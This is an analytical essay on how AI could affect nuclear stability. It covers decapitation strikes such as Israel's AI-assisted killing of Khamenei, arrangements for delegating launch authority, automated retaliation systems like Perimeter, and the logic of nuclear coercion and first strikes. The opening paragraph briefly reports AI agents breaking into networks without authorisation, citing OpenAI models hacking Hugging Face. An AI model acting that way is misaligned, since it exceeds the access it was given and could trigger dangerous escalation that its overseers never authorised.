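Where conventional and nuclear forces share a network, a cyberattack meant to help win a conventional battle could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. AI agents could also break into a network without any government ordering it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. If an agent entered a military network in the same way, the defender would have little time to establish that it was an accident.

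Lindsay sees the greatest danger when a state with a small arsenal and weak cyber defenses faces a nuclear power with strong offensive capabilities, as North Korea does with the United States. Goldstein and Salib expect states like North Korea to take precautions such as automatic firing. These would make blocking launch orders less useful to an attacker, but they would also make an accidental nuclear launch more likely.

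## Could killing the leadership prevent retaliation?

An attacker that could not block a launch order might try to kill everyone able to give one. A *decapitation strike* is meant to kill or cut off the leaders who can order retaliation or run the state. The attacker may want to delay retaliation until its other weapons arrive, or to bring down the regime. The killing of Iran's leaders in 2025 and 2026 is the best recent evidence on whether a strike can achieve either aim, although Iran had no nuclear weapons.

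### How Israel found Khamenei

The fullest account of the strike that killed Ali Khamenei on 28 February 2026 is The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*. It relies on anonymous Israeli officials, who had reason to advertise their success. The officials traced many of the methods to an exchange of cyberattacks with Iran about five years earlier. Israel's visible retaliation disrupted traffic in Tehran and closed gas stations. Meanwhile Unit 8200, the Israeli military's cyber and eavesdropping branch, was intercepting phone calls and breaking into street cameras, payment platforms and the databases in which Iran's security forces listed emergency shelters for leaders.

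Iran had made this easier by routing its communications through a few central hubs so that it could cut off the internet during unrest. Messages from the leaders' guards, advisers and relatives passed through the same hubs. In 2025 Iran restricted phone use by security guards, but Israeli officials said the restriction hindered them only briefly, because guards checked their phones as soon as their shifts ended. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, also recruited spies inside the regime.

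For much of the year before the attack, Israel monitored almost weekly meetings between Khamenei and his closest advisers. The CIA had also been tracking him for months, according to *'Thought they'd never be caught'* (Williams, 2026). The American and Israeli war plan opened with a strike on Khamenei and these advisers. When Israel learned that a meeting set for the evening of 28 February had moved to the morning, the attackers moved the strike earlier. Missiles from Israeli jets hit the leadership compound in central Tehran at around 9:40 a.m., about two hours after the jets took off.

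The strike killed Khamenei along with the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, the defense minister, the head of the armed forces and at least a dozen other senior officials. Khamenei's son Mojtaba was badly injured but survived, partly because he had stepped into a garden.

The victims had made themselves easy to kill by meeting above ground, even though a network of tunnels and bunkers lay beneath the compound. They did this when the United States had just finished its largest military buildup in the region in two decades. "Nobody can explain it," an Israeli official told the Inquirer. Khamenei had reportedly gone to a bunker during the war of June 2025, and the same intelligence might not have been enough to kill him there.

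### The part AI played

Israeli officials told the Inquirer that a new, classified AI platform searched the stolen data for clues to leaders' movements. Raz Zimmt, an Iran specialist who once served in Unit 8200, said that AI let Israel process data it had previously only been able to collect. According to the Irish Times (2026), Israel also applied social network analysis, which maps who is connected to whom, to billions of data points to find unexpected centers of decision-making. That method is decades older than today's AI. Two anonymous sources told the Associated Press that hacked cameras were used to help plan the attack, according to Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*.

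These accounts are good evidence that AI helped Israel understand how Iran's leaders lived and moved. They don't establish that AI discovered the meeting or its new time, which a spy or an intercepted call could have revealed.

Other accounts credit AI with much more. OECD's *AI-Driven Surveillance Enables Assassination of Iran's Supreme Leader* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes AI systems as "directly leading to the fatal operation". Howard's *How AI is shaping the war in Iran* (2026) also credits AI-driven data with enabling the strike. Oded Ailam, a former Mossad division head quoted by Rudaw, said "sixty seconds is all it took", but years of spying preceded the strike. Jones and Kinsella's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’* (2026) treats AI as the latest of many technologies that have shortened the time between finding a target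 and attacking it.

President Trump was almost certainly exaggerating when he claimed that American satellites could read the name on a visitor's badge. A satellite 250 kilometers up with a mirror as wide as the Hubble telescope's could not distinguish details smaller than about seven centimeters, even through perfectly clear air.

Attackers have nevertheless become much better at finding leaders. Human Rights Watch found in *Off Target* (2003) that none of the 50 acknowledged American air strikes on Iraqi leaders during the 2003 invasion killed its target. Planners often relied on satellite phone signals, which gave a position only to within about 100 meters.

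Israel's intelligence had gaps even in 2026. In early March, Israel bombed a building in Qom where it expected dozens of clerics to be choosing Khamenei's successor, but they had met online. An Israeli defense official said afterward that the aim was to prevent the meeting, not to kill the clerics.

### Iran's commanders and Nicolás Maduro

Israel opened the war of June 2025 by killing much of Iran's military command. One target was Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who ran the Revolutionary Guards' missile force. A former Israeli officer told the Inquirer that Israel redirected the missile aimed at Hajizadeh in mid-flight as he walked from his office to a nearby apartment.

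Iran launched drones at Israel within hours but fired no ballistic missiles until that evening. A similar delay would give a nuclear attacker far more than the 15 minutes or so it might need to strike silos. But Israel was also bombing launchers that day, so the commanders' deaths may explain only part of the delay. In February 2026, Iran lost its supreme leader as well as its top commanders. Its missile units had prepared to fight without central direction, and they still fired the same day.

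On 3 January 2026, two months before Khamenei's death, American special forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, alive in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the military had used Anthropic's Claude in the operation, though what the model did remains unclear. Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over within days, and most of his government stayed in office. Such a raid requires helicopters and troops in the enemy's capital for hours, which would give the officials of a nuclear-armed state plenty of time to launch.

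### The Iranian regime after the killings

By late March 2026, the Israeli military had counted more than 250 senior Iranian officials killed since the war began. The subordinates who replaced them were often more militant. Iranians did not protest in the streets while bombs were falling and a crackdown seemed likely, and Israeli officials described the regime as battered but stable. Al-Monitor's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) reports that Trump claimed in March to have achieved regime change, but that Iran quickly filled the vacancies and kept fighting. Tasnim, an Iranian state-affiliated news agency, conceded that AI had given the attackers tactical superiority but argued that it had brought them no strategic success, according to Shafaq News' *US-Israeli AI advantage has not translated into strategic victory against Iran* (2026).

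According to *Kurds, Ahmadinejad and a march on Tehran* (Eyal, 2026), Israel planned to combine the killings with a Kurdish invasion, mass protests and an alternative leader, former president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. The United States halted the central operation amid disagreements within the Israeli government. The war therefore shows that Iran's regime could survive the loss of its leaders, but not whether it would have survived a ground offensive at the same time.

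Mojtaba Khamenei became supreme leader a week after his father's death and went into hiding. By August he had not used a phone or computer for more than 150 days, according to ynetnews' *Hasn't used a phone, computer for over 150 days* (2026), so the Israeli and American agencies hunting him were relying on spies and leakers. An AI platform can't learn much about a man who produces almost no data, though it can study the people around him. Iran's foreign minister admitted in July that the intelligence breach behind the February strike was still open, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *הייתי שם* (2026).

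Hiding also makes it harder for a leader to rule. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reports that the new leader missed his father's main funeral ceremonies and sent no written message. The same month, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) described a group of military, clerical and civilian figures making the decisions.

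By December, though, he was consolidating power, according to *Tehran Games* (Azizi, 2026). He still communicated only in writing or through deputies. In August he had appointed Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards in the 1980s, to head the council that runs national security policy. On 30 November Rezaei said that Iran would keep the Strait of Hormuz closed until Washington met seven conditions. Nine months after the strike, the dead leader's son held his father's office, and hardliners close to the son were gaining influence.

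### Does killing a leader end a regime or a war?

Iran's experience is common among autocracies. *When Dictators Die* (2016), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, examined the 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92 percent of cases. Most of them died naturally, however, and an illness gives a regime time to agree on a successor.

Killings are harder to study because assassins may choose countries that are already unstable. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken therefore compared successful attempts on national leaders with failed ones, reasoning that luck often decides whether a bullet hits. Between 1875 and 2004, a country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. Killing a leader also appeared to intensify small conflicts,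 and there was weaker evidence that it shortened large wars.

This suggests that killing an autocrat can change a country, although most autocracies did not become democracies afterward. The attackers were mostly individuals or domestic groups. A killing by a foreign air force might have a different effect, since bombing can rally people behind the government or frighten them out of protesting.

Research on insurgent groups is divided. *Does Decapitation Work?* (Patrick Johnston, 2012) found that governments were roughly 25 to 30 percentage points more likely to defeat an insurgency after a successful attempt to remove its leader than after a failed one. *When Heads Roll* (Jenna Jordan, 2009) found that large, old and religious organizations usually survived the loss of their leaders. A state with ministries, an army and rules of succession is probably more like those organizations.

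Even a precise strike that kills a leader may not decide a war. In April 1996 Russia killed the Chechen president, Dzhokhar Dudayev, apparently by homing in on his satellite phone. Chechen forces recaptured Grozny that August, and Russia agreed to withdraw.

### How nuclear-armed states prepare for a leader's death

Most states can survive losing a leader because someone else eventually takes over. A nuclear-armed state also needs someone who can order retaliation within minutes. A ruler who hid like Mojtaba Khamenei and communicated by letter could not launch on warning.

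Nuclear-armed states have found several solutions.

| State | Arrangement | Who could act if the leader were dead |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Legal succession | The vice president, then other officials in a fixed order |
| United Kingdom | Letters of last resort | The commander of a missile submarine |
| Russia | Perimeter, if it is still in use | An officer in a protected bunker |
| India | Alternate chains of command, approved in 2003 | Not public |
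| North Korea | A 2022 law and a 2026 constitutional article | Perhaps the state nuclear command organization |

A new British prime minister writes identical letters to the commanders of the missile submarines, with instructions to follow if Britain is destroyed. The options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the choice to the commander, and placing the submarine under an ally's command. A commander opens the letter only after concluding that Britain has been destroyed, and one of the checks is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. Officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office, so an attacker cannot know whether killing the government would prevent retaliation.

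*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, semi-autonomous, though people often describe it as a machine that would launch Russia's missiles by itself. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to a relatively junior official in a bunker, who would decide whether to fire.

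Governments have also given commanders launch authority in advance. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this for various circumstances, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the same study.

Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of killing or cutting off each person who can order a launch. If only the ruler can do so, the attacker has a 90 percent chance of preventing an order. If three people can, the chance falls to 73 percent, and with ten it falls to 35 percent. These figures assume that the attacker has to find each person separately. A single strike killed Khamenei and his top commanders because they were in one compound. Delegating launch authority to ten people therefore adds little protection if they all gather in one place.

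Nuclear powers appear to take the danger seriously. After Khamenei's death, Russian security services switched off a video surveillance system meant to protect Russia's leaders, according to NEWSru.co.il's *FT* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report. The services presumably feared that an enemy could watch through it, as Israel had watched through Tehran's cameras.

### What North Korea's rules require

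In May 2026, news reports claimed that North Korea's constitution now required its forces to launch nuclear weapons if an enemy killed Kim Jong Un. The News International's *North Korea ‘will fire nuclear weapon’ if Kim is killed* (2026) attributes the claim to a South Korean intelligence briefing. But the clause it quotes, under which a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately", comes from Article 3 of North Korea's nuclear policy law.

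The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) translates the new Article 89 of North Korea's constitution, which gives Kim command of the nuclear forces as chairman of the State Affairs Commission. The article adds that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces to the state nuclear command organization". The institute's summary of a South Korean ministry report says that he *should* delegate, but the translated article only permits it. The institute says North Korea had never mentioned nuclear delegation before.

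North Korea adopted the automatic-launch clause in September 2022, before Khamenei's death. Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, told reporters that automatic retaliation may already have been policy but that "Iran was the wake-up call". Khamenei's death may therefore explain the new emphasis on the clause.

The two texts are compatible, because the law orders a strike and the constitution lets Kim choose in advance who would carry it out. Neither says that a computer would make the decision. In the 2022 law, "automatically" seems to mean that forces would follow an existing plan without waiting for a new order. The condition for launching is broader than Kim's death, because an attack only has to endanger the command system. A conventional strike on a headquarters or a cyberattack might qualify.

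The institute suggests that North Korea made the change because South Korea openly plans precision strikes on the North's leaders and launchers, and because the North is spreading its weapons across more platforms, some of which could lose contact with Pyongyang in a war. But delegating launch authority conflicts with Kim's wish for absolute control, and nobody outside the regime knows whether he has delegated any. That uncertainty may deter an attacker who would otherwise expect Kim's death to stop a launch.

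### Would automatic retaliation be more believable?

An automated system would carry out a nuclear threat even if doing so was suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes such a threat more believable, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other AI launches automatically when Russia's early-warning systems detect the NATO attack.

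They ran the experiment three times in the United Kingdom:

| Participants | Design | Did automation make a launch seem likelier? | Did it make people more willing to back down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Each read one version | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes; 20 percent strongly opposed defying Putin, against 10.9 percent |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Each read one version, with milder wording | Yes | No statistically significant effect |
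| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | Each read both versions in random order | No; 39.1 percent against 38.5 percent | Yes; support for defying Putin was about nine points lower |

Oddly, automation made members of Parliament more willing to back down without making them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in control, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The finding needs repeating, because it rests on a nine-point difference among only 117 participants.

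The experiments also favored automation by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would have to decide whether to believe that the system was on. The Soviet Union never publicly announced Perimeter during the Cold War, so the system could do little to deter an enemy that did not know about it.

A threat to protect an invasion is also quite different from a threat to avenge a dead leader. In the Estonian scenario, Putin can choose whether to launch, and participants already thought there was a substantial chance that he would. In a decapitation strike, the attacker hopes to bring the chance of retaliation close to zero by leaving nobody able to choose to launch. Automation might matter more there, but the experiments did not test that case. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note that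 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin want an American Dead Hand for defensive reasons. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a state could use one to shield aggression, and they do not recommend building one.

### The risk of an accidental launch

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. According to War on the Rocks, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a malfunction because the number was suspiciously small and the radars had not detected any missiles. A system programmed to fire on that warning alone might have started a nuclear war, but Perimeter would not have fired because it also required signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and a broken link to the leadership.

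The danger therefore depends heavily on what triggers the system. A system that waits for an explosion avoids most false alarms but gives up the protection of launching on warning.

AI could make the choice harder. A model would have no data from real nuclear wars to learn from, and its reasoning may be difficult to check. Keeping a person in the process helps only if that person is willing to overrule the machine, and people often trust computers too much. An attacker with a large AI lead might also hack the automatic system to stop it from firing, and could set it off by mistake.

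The United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but Russia has not, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls human control necessary but not sufficient, partly because governments have not agreed on what it means.

Delegating to people carries similar risks. As an illustration, if ten commanders can each order a launch, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of doing so wrongly, the chance of a wrongful launch is about 1 percent a year and almost 10 percent over a decade. Based on the historical record, the chance of an attempt to disarm a given nuclear-armed state is at most about 0.6 percent a year. At the assumed error rate, permanent delegation would make nuclear war more likely even if it deterred every such attempt.

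A ruler might delegate launch authority despite the risk of an accident, because delegation protects his life while everyone shares the risk. He could reduce that risk by delegating only in a crisis, or by requiring two commanders to agree. But if he waits for a crisis, he may die before giving the order, as Khamenei might have on a morning when he apparently expected no attack.

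## Would an ability to disarm be used, or win concessions?

If an AI lead let one state disarm a nuclear-armed rival, that state could attack, or it could threaten to attack unless the rival made concessions. The nearest historical parallel is the period from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, so no rival could retaliate with them.

### The American monopoly

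Some people wanted the United States to exploit its atomic monopoly before it ended. In January 1946 Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy an unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell favored threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000), the historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread. Its advocates were often cryptic because attacking first went against a powerful American ideal.

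An American atomic strike would also probably not have won the war. Declassified US figures show that the United States had 13 atomic bombs in mid-1947 and 50 a year later, and it had few aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949 a military committee studied a plan for atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attacks to kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. It did not expect them to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

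American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a first Soviet test, but the Soviet Union exploded a bomb eight weeks after that estimate.

Political objections to attacking the Soviet Union persisted after the American nuclear monopoly ended. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a nuclear attack on the country. NSC-68, a policy review that reached President Truman in April 1950, said that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and would probably not make Moscow capitulate. That August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. The State Department disowned his speech, and a week later Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

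### What the monopoly won from Moscow

The United States got few visible concessions from the Soviet Union in these years. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make Moscow easier to deal with, but a conference of foreign ministers in September 1945 broke up without agreement. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that would have let the United States keep its bombs until the whole system was working. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin that June. Truman sent about 60 bombers to Britain, none equipped to carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted until May 1949, and the airlift probably did more than the bombers to end it.

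Some historians have argued that Truman dropped atomic bombs on Japan partly to intimidate Moscow. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* calls this thesis overstated. If intimidation was one of his aims, he gained little from it.

These years are weaker evidence against nuclear coercion than they seem, because the United States hardly attempted it. *Standoffs*, a chapter of a 2017 book by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, lists cases from 1945 to 2001 in which a nuclear-armed state threatened force to make another state change its behavior. It includes no American threat against the Soviet Union before 1962.

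Truman also had a much smaller military advantage than a state able to disarm Russia or China would have today. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons, but its army could have retaliated by occupying much of Europe, and the United States had too few bombs to prevent that. A state able to disarm Russia or China would probably have thousands of accurate warheads.

### Do larger arsenals win crises?

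Two papers in the January 2013 issue of *International Organization* appear to contradict each other. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) found that nuclear weapons do not make compellent threats more effective. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) found that the state with the larger arsenal is more likely to win a nuclear crisis.

| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
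|---|---|---|
| Cases | 210 threats from 1918 to 2001, by states with and without nuclear weapons | 26 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents, each counted once from either side |
| What counts as success | The target meets every demand and the challenger uses no force | The state wins the crisis |
| Main comparison | States with and without nuclear weapons | States with more and fewer warheads than their opponents |
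| Result | Threats succeeded 20 percent of the time with nuclear weapons and 32 percent without | The state with more warheads won more often |

Sechser and Fuhrmann then adjusted for conventional power, past conflicts and whether the dispute concerned territory or leadership. The predicted success rate was 29 percent for a nuclear-armed challenger and 41 percent for one without nuclear weapons, a difference that could be due to chance. The result did not change when they counted each side's warheads instead of only noting who had them.

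Their explanation is that a challenger usually wants territory, hostages or a change of policy, and a nuclear explosion is a poor way to get any of these. Using a nuclear weapon would also drive away the challenger's allies and isolate it internationally, and most disputes aren't worth that. Britain's nuclear weapons did not get Argentina to leave the Falkland Islands in 1982, and America's did not get Iran to free the hostages taken in Tehran in 1979.

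Matthew Kroenig starts from Schelling's contest of resolve. He argues that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a higher risk of one, so a larger arsenal gives it more resolve. In a roundtable that the scholarly review forum H-Diplo/ISSF published on Kroenig's later book, Charles Glaser replied that Kroenig had not overcome the older argument that superiority matters little once both sides can destroy each other.

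Kroenig's result is also fragile. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, found a coding error that had sorted his 26 pairs into only 17 groups, which made the result look more certain than it was. Correcting the error raised the p-value, the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if superiority made no difference, from 0.003 to 0.039. A better adjustment for the small sample raised it to 0.072, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. They found a more consistent link between winning and an assured second-strike capability, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases.

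The two teams disagree partly because they measured different things. Kroenig's data include crises in which neither side tried to coerce the other. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers into the Congo to rescue hostages, and Moscow denounced the operation. The data list this as an American victory over the Soviet Union, though Washington had demanded nothing from Moscow. Both findings could be true if a larger arsenal helps a state stand firm but rarely makes an opponent give up something it already has.

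*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), by Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald, offers another explanation. Nuclear crises work in different ways, so a study's result depends heavily on which ones it includes. In their framework, it matters whether either side has a reason to use nuclear weapons first. A disarming capability would create a very strong reason to do so, which was present in few past crises.

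### How rare real nuclear threats are

Most of the cases in both data sets did not involve a nuclear threat. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found only ten demands since 1945 that a state had backed with at least an implied threat to use a nuclear weapon. Of the 50 threats by nuclear-armed states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, only six met that standard.

Downes and Glaser judge that three of the ten plausibly succeeded:

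- the American threat to drop more atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945
- the American demand that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba in 1962
- the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969, after which China returned to border talks.

Even these judgments are uncertain. Sechser and Fuhrmann count the 1969 demand for talks as a failure in their statistics, because China agreed only after fighting, but describe it as apparently successful in their case study. They count the Soviet threat against Britain and France during the Suez crisis of 1956 as a success, but Downes and Glaser do not, because they think the two countries withdrew for other reasons. There are so few cases that reclassifying one changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

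Downes and Glaser explain the mixed record by arguing that when a crisis builds slowly, a state that cares little about the dispute or fears the other's arsenal usually backs down early. The opponents who remain are well matched, so the nuclear balance no longer predicts who will win. A surprise threat works differently because the target has not yet taken the other side's nuclear advantage into account. Japan, for example, did not know that the United States had an atomic bomb until August 1945. A state that suddenly revealed a convincing AI-enabled ability to disarm its rival might have a similar advantage, at least until the rival adapted.

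A rival that already knew about the capability might make concessions before anyone threatened it, and data sets of threats would not include such concessions. Downes and Glaser doubt that this has happened often, since a state can usually wait for a demand and concede then.

### Does either data set include a disarming capability?

Neither data set includes a state that could reliably disarm its opponent. Both studies mainly compare numbers of warheads, and a state can have far more warheads than its opponent without being able to destroy all of the opponent's. In 1962 the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but Kennedy could not be sure of escaping retaliation.

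Threats by nuclear-armed states against states without nuclear weapons may be the most relevant cases, since a disarmed state would be in the same position. In *Standoffs*, these threats succeeded 16 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for all other threats. Most targets refused, and they apparently did not expect a nuclear attack.

Disarming a rival would therefore not guarantee its obedience, though it would make a conventional war against it much less dangerous. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, and Serbia refused to stop its campaign in Kosovo in 1998, until the United States and its allies forced them to. Force might fail against a larger or more determined country. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had clear technological superiority over its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars.

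### Why a target might refuse

A state that yields to a threat may invite another. Suppose the target would lose 5 by meeting a demand, while refusing carries a 10 percent chance of an attack in which it would lose 100. The expected loss from refusing is 10, so the target should give in to a single demand. If it expects two more demands of the same size, it would lose 15 by giving in to all three, so it should refuse the first.

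Sechser made a version of this argument in *Goliath's Curse* (2010) to explain why powerful states often fail to coerce weak ones. The target worries about its reputation, because a state that gives in once looks like an easy victim. A powerful challenger can promise to stop after one concession, but it will be just as able to make threats next year. An ability to disarm the target makes the threat more believable, but it worsens this problem by making the promise to stop less believable.

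The target has the most reason to resist a demand to give up its nuclear weapons, because complying would leave it with less to bargain with next time. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons program in 2003, and eight years later rebels with NATO air support overthrew him. A limited demand is easier to accept, especially if the challenger offers a concession too. In return for the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

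A leading state could also avoid making one large demand and apply gradual pressure below the nuclear threshold.

### When would a strike be worth the risk?

If threats failed, the leading state would have to decide whether to attack. Let *p* be the chance that a strike prevents all retaliation, *V* the attacker's gain if it does, and *D* the damage the attacker suffers if it fails. Let *I* be the cost of striking even when everything goes to plan. The expected value of striking is *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*. If doing nothing is worth zero, a strike is better only when

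*V* > (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses this formula to represent a nuclear standoff. With *D* at 100 and *I* at 1, the gain needed to justify a strike falls quickly as the attacker becomes more confident:

| Chance of complete success | Gain needed |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 102 |
| 80 percent | 26.3 |
| 90 percent | 12.2 |
| 95 percent | 6.3 |
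| 99 percent | 2.0 |

If a disarming strike has a 50 percent chance of success, the gain has to be worth slightly more than the damage from retaliation to justify it. At 95 percent, the gain only has to be worth about a sixteenth of that damage. An AI lead could therefore make a strike much more tempting without making success certain. But few political aims are worth even a sixteenth of the damage from losing several cities.

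An attacker would be far better off with a 95 percent chance of destroying all of China's warheads than with a certainty of destroying 95 percent of them, which would leave China with about 31.

### Doubt, fear and delay

The formula treats *p* as known, but a leader would have only an estimate. Suppose advisers put the chance of success at 99 percent, and the leader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that they are wrong and the true figure is 50 percent. The overall chance of success is then about 89 percent, and the gain needed rises from 2 to about 13. A very cautious leader might plan for the 50 percent figure, which would require a gain of 102.

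Fear of being attacked has the opposite effect, because doing nothing is no longer safe. If there is a chance *q* that the rival will strike first and cause the same damage *D*, the threshold becomes (*I* + (1 − *p* − *q*)*D*) / *p*. With a 50 percent chance of success, the gain needed is 102 if the leader sees no danger of attack, 52 if the danger is 25 percent, and only 2 if it is 50 percent. In the last case *D* drops out of the formula, so even a far more destructive war would not deter the attacker.

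Tan finds the same effect in a race to build artificial general intelligence. If a dangerous system would ruin the loser as well as the winner, a state that holds back can still be ruined by a reckless rival, so the size of the disaster gives neither state a reason to wait. This result depends on strong assumptions, including that the winner takes nearly everything. But a government that believed them might think losing the race would be as bad as nuclear war, and consider a strike it would otherwise reject.

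These fears can increase each other, a process Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A state that expects to be disarmed may prepare to fire early. Its rival sees the preparations, becomes more afraid of an attack and has more reason to strike first.

When the leader is less afraid, waiting can be valuable, because a nuclear strike is irreversible and may still be possible later. Suppose a successful strike would be worth 20 to the leader whose advisers might be wrong. Striking immediately has an expected value of about 6. If a year of study would reveal whether the advisers were right, the leader could wait and strike only if they were, which would raise the expected value to about 14 if the opportunity lasted. Waiting is better as long as the opportunity has at least a 42 percent chance of lasting the year. A leader who expects the rival to close the gap within months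 would have more reason to strike at once.

### Can a leader trust an attack that nobody has tested?

A year of study would reveal much less than that example assumes. An attacker can practice parts of a disarming strike separately, but it cannot test whether they would work together against a rival that is trying to survive. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for attempts at disarmament, it would need about 300 successes in a row to be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than 1 percent of the time. It might be able to test a single sensor that many times, but it could not run one full trial of a disarming strike.

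An AI system could estimate *p* by simulating the war millions of times, but the simulations would miss the same things as a model of a command network. If the system had also planned the attack, its estimate would not be an independent check.

The rival's own use of AI adds to the uncertainty. The Modern War Institute expects leads in the contest between hiding and finding to be short-lived and hard to assess while they last. It thinks this may make leaders less willing to strike first but may also lead them to build more weapons and spy more aggressively.

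A strong ability to disarm an opponent has gone unused at least once. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, outlined a surprise attack on the Soviet Union's bombers and its few long-range missiles. Fred Kaplan recounts in *JFK's First-Strike Plan* (2001) that Kaysen expected fewer than a million Soviet deaths and saw a fair chance of substantial success. But even a few surviving Soviet weapons could have killed millions of Americans, and Kennedy did not order the attack.

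### How strong is the nuclear taboo?

Leaders may also hold back because they think using nuclear weapons is wrong. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald argued that a norm against using them helps explain why the United States has not done so since 1945, even against enemies that could not retaliate. *Nuclear Shibboleths* contrasts this moral explanation with one based on fear of retaliation, and describes survey experiments researchers have used to compare the two.

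In the best-known experiment, *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, and varied how likely each strike was to succeed. Fewer than one in five people preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, but about half did when it was twice as likely to work. Press and his colleagues concluded that most Americans judge nuclear weapons mainly by their usefulness. Many of those who opposed the nuclear strike were worried about setting a precedent.

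In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked participants about a hypothetical war in which a nuclear attack on an Iranian city could spare the United States an invasion that would kill many American troops. Almost 60 percent approved of an attack expected to kill 100,000 civilians, and approval was about as high when the expected toll was 2 million.

These experiments are good evidence that the public would not reliably stop a president from using nuclear weapons. They are weaker evidence about what a president would do, because participants were not responsible for any deaths and the imagined enemies could not destroy American cities. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly examined declassified records of wargames and found that American officials and experts were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents who had none.

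### What could weaken restraint?

In the strike formula, moral and political objections raise *I*, the downside of an attack that succeeds. If a leader set *I* at 20 instead of 1, the gain needed to justify an attack with a 95 percent chance of success would rise from 6.3 to 26.3. Low-yield warheads could lower *I* again, as Pimpale expects. The survey results partly support him, since many participants cared more about whether the attack would work than about which weapon it used. But a leader worried about precedent would object to any nuclear explosion, however few people it killed.

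States may also show the least restraint when the stakes are highest. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, Dan Reiter questions whether a state in such a crisis would care much about international backlash or the precedent it was setting. A government that expected a rival's AI to end its independence might well ignore both.

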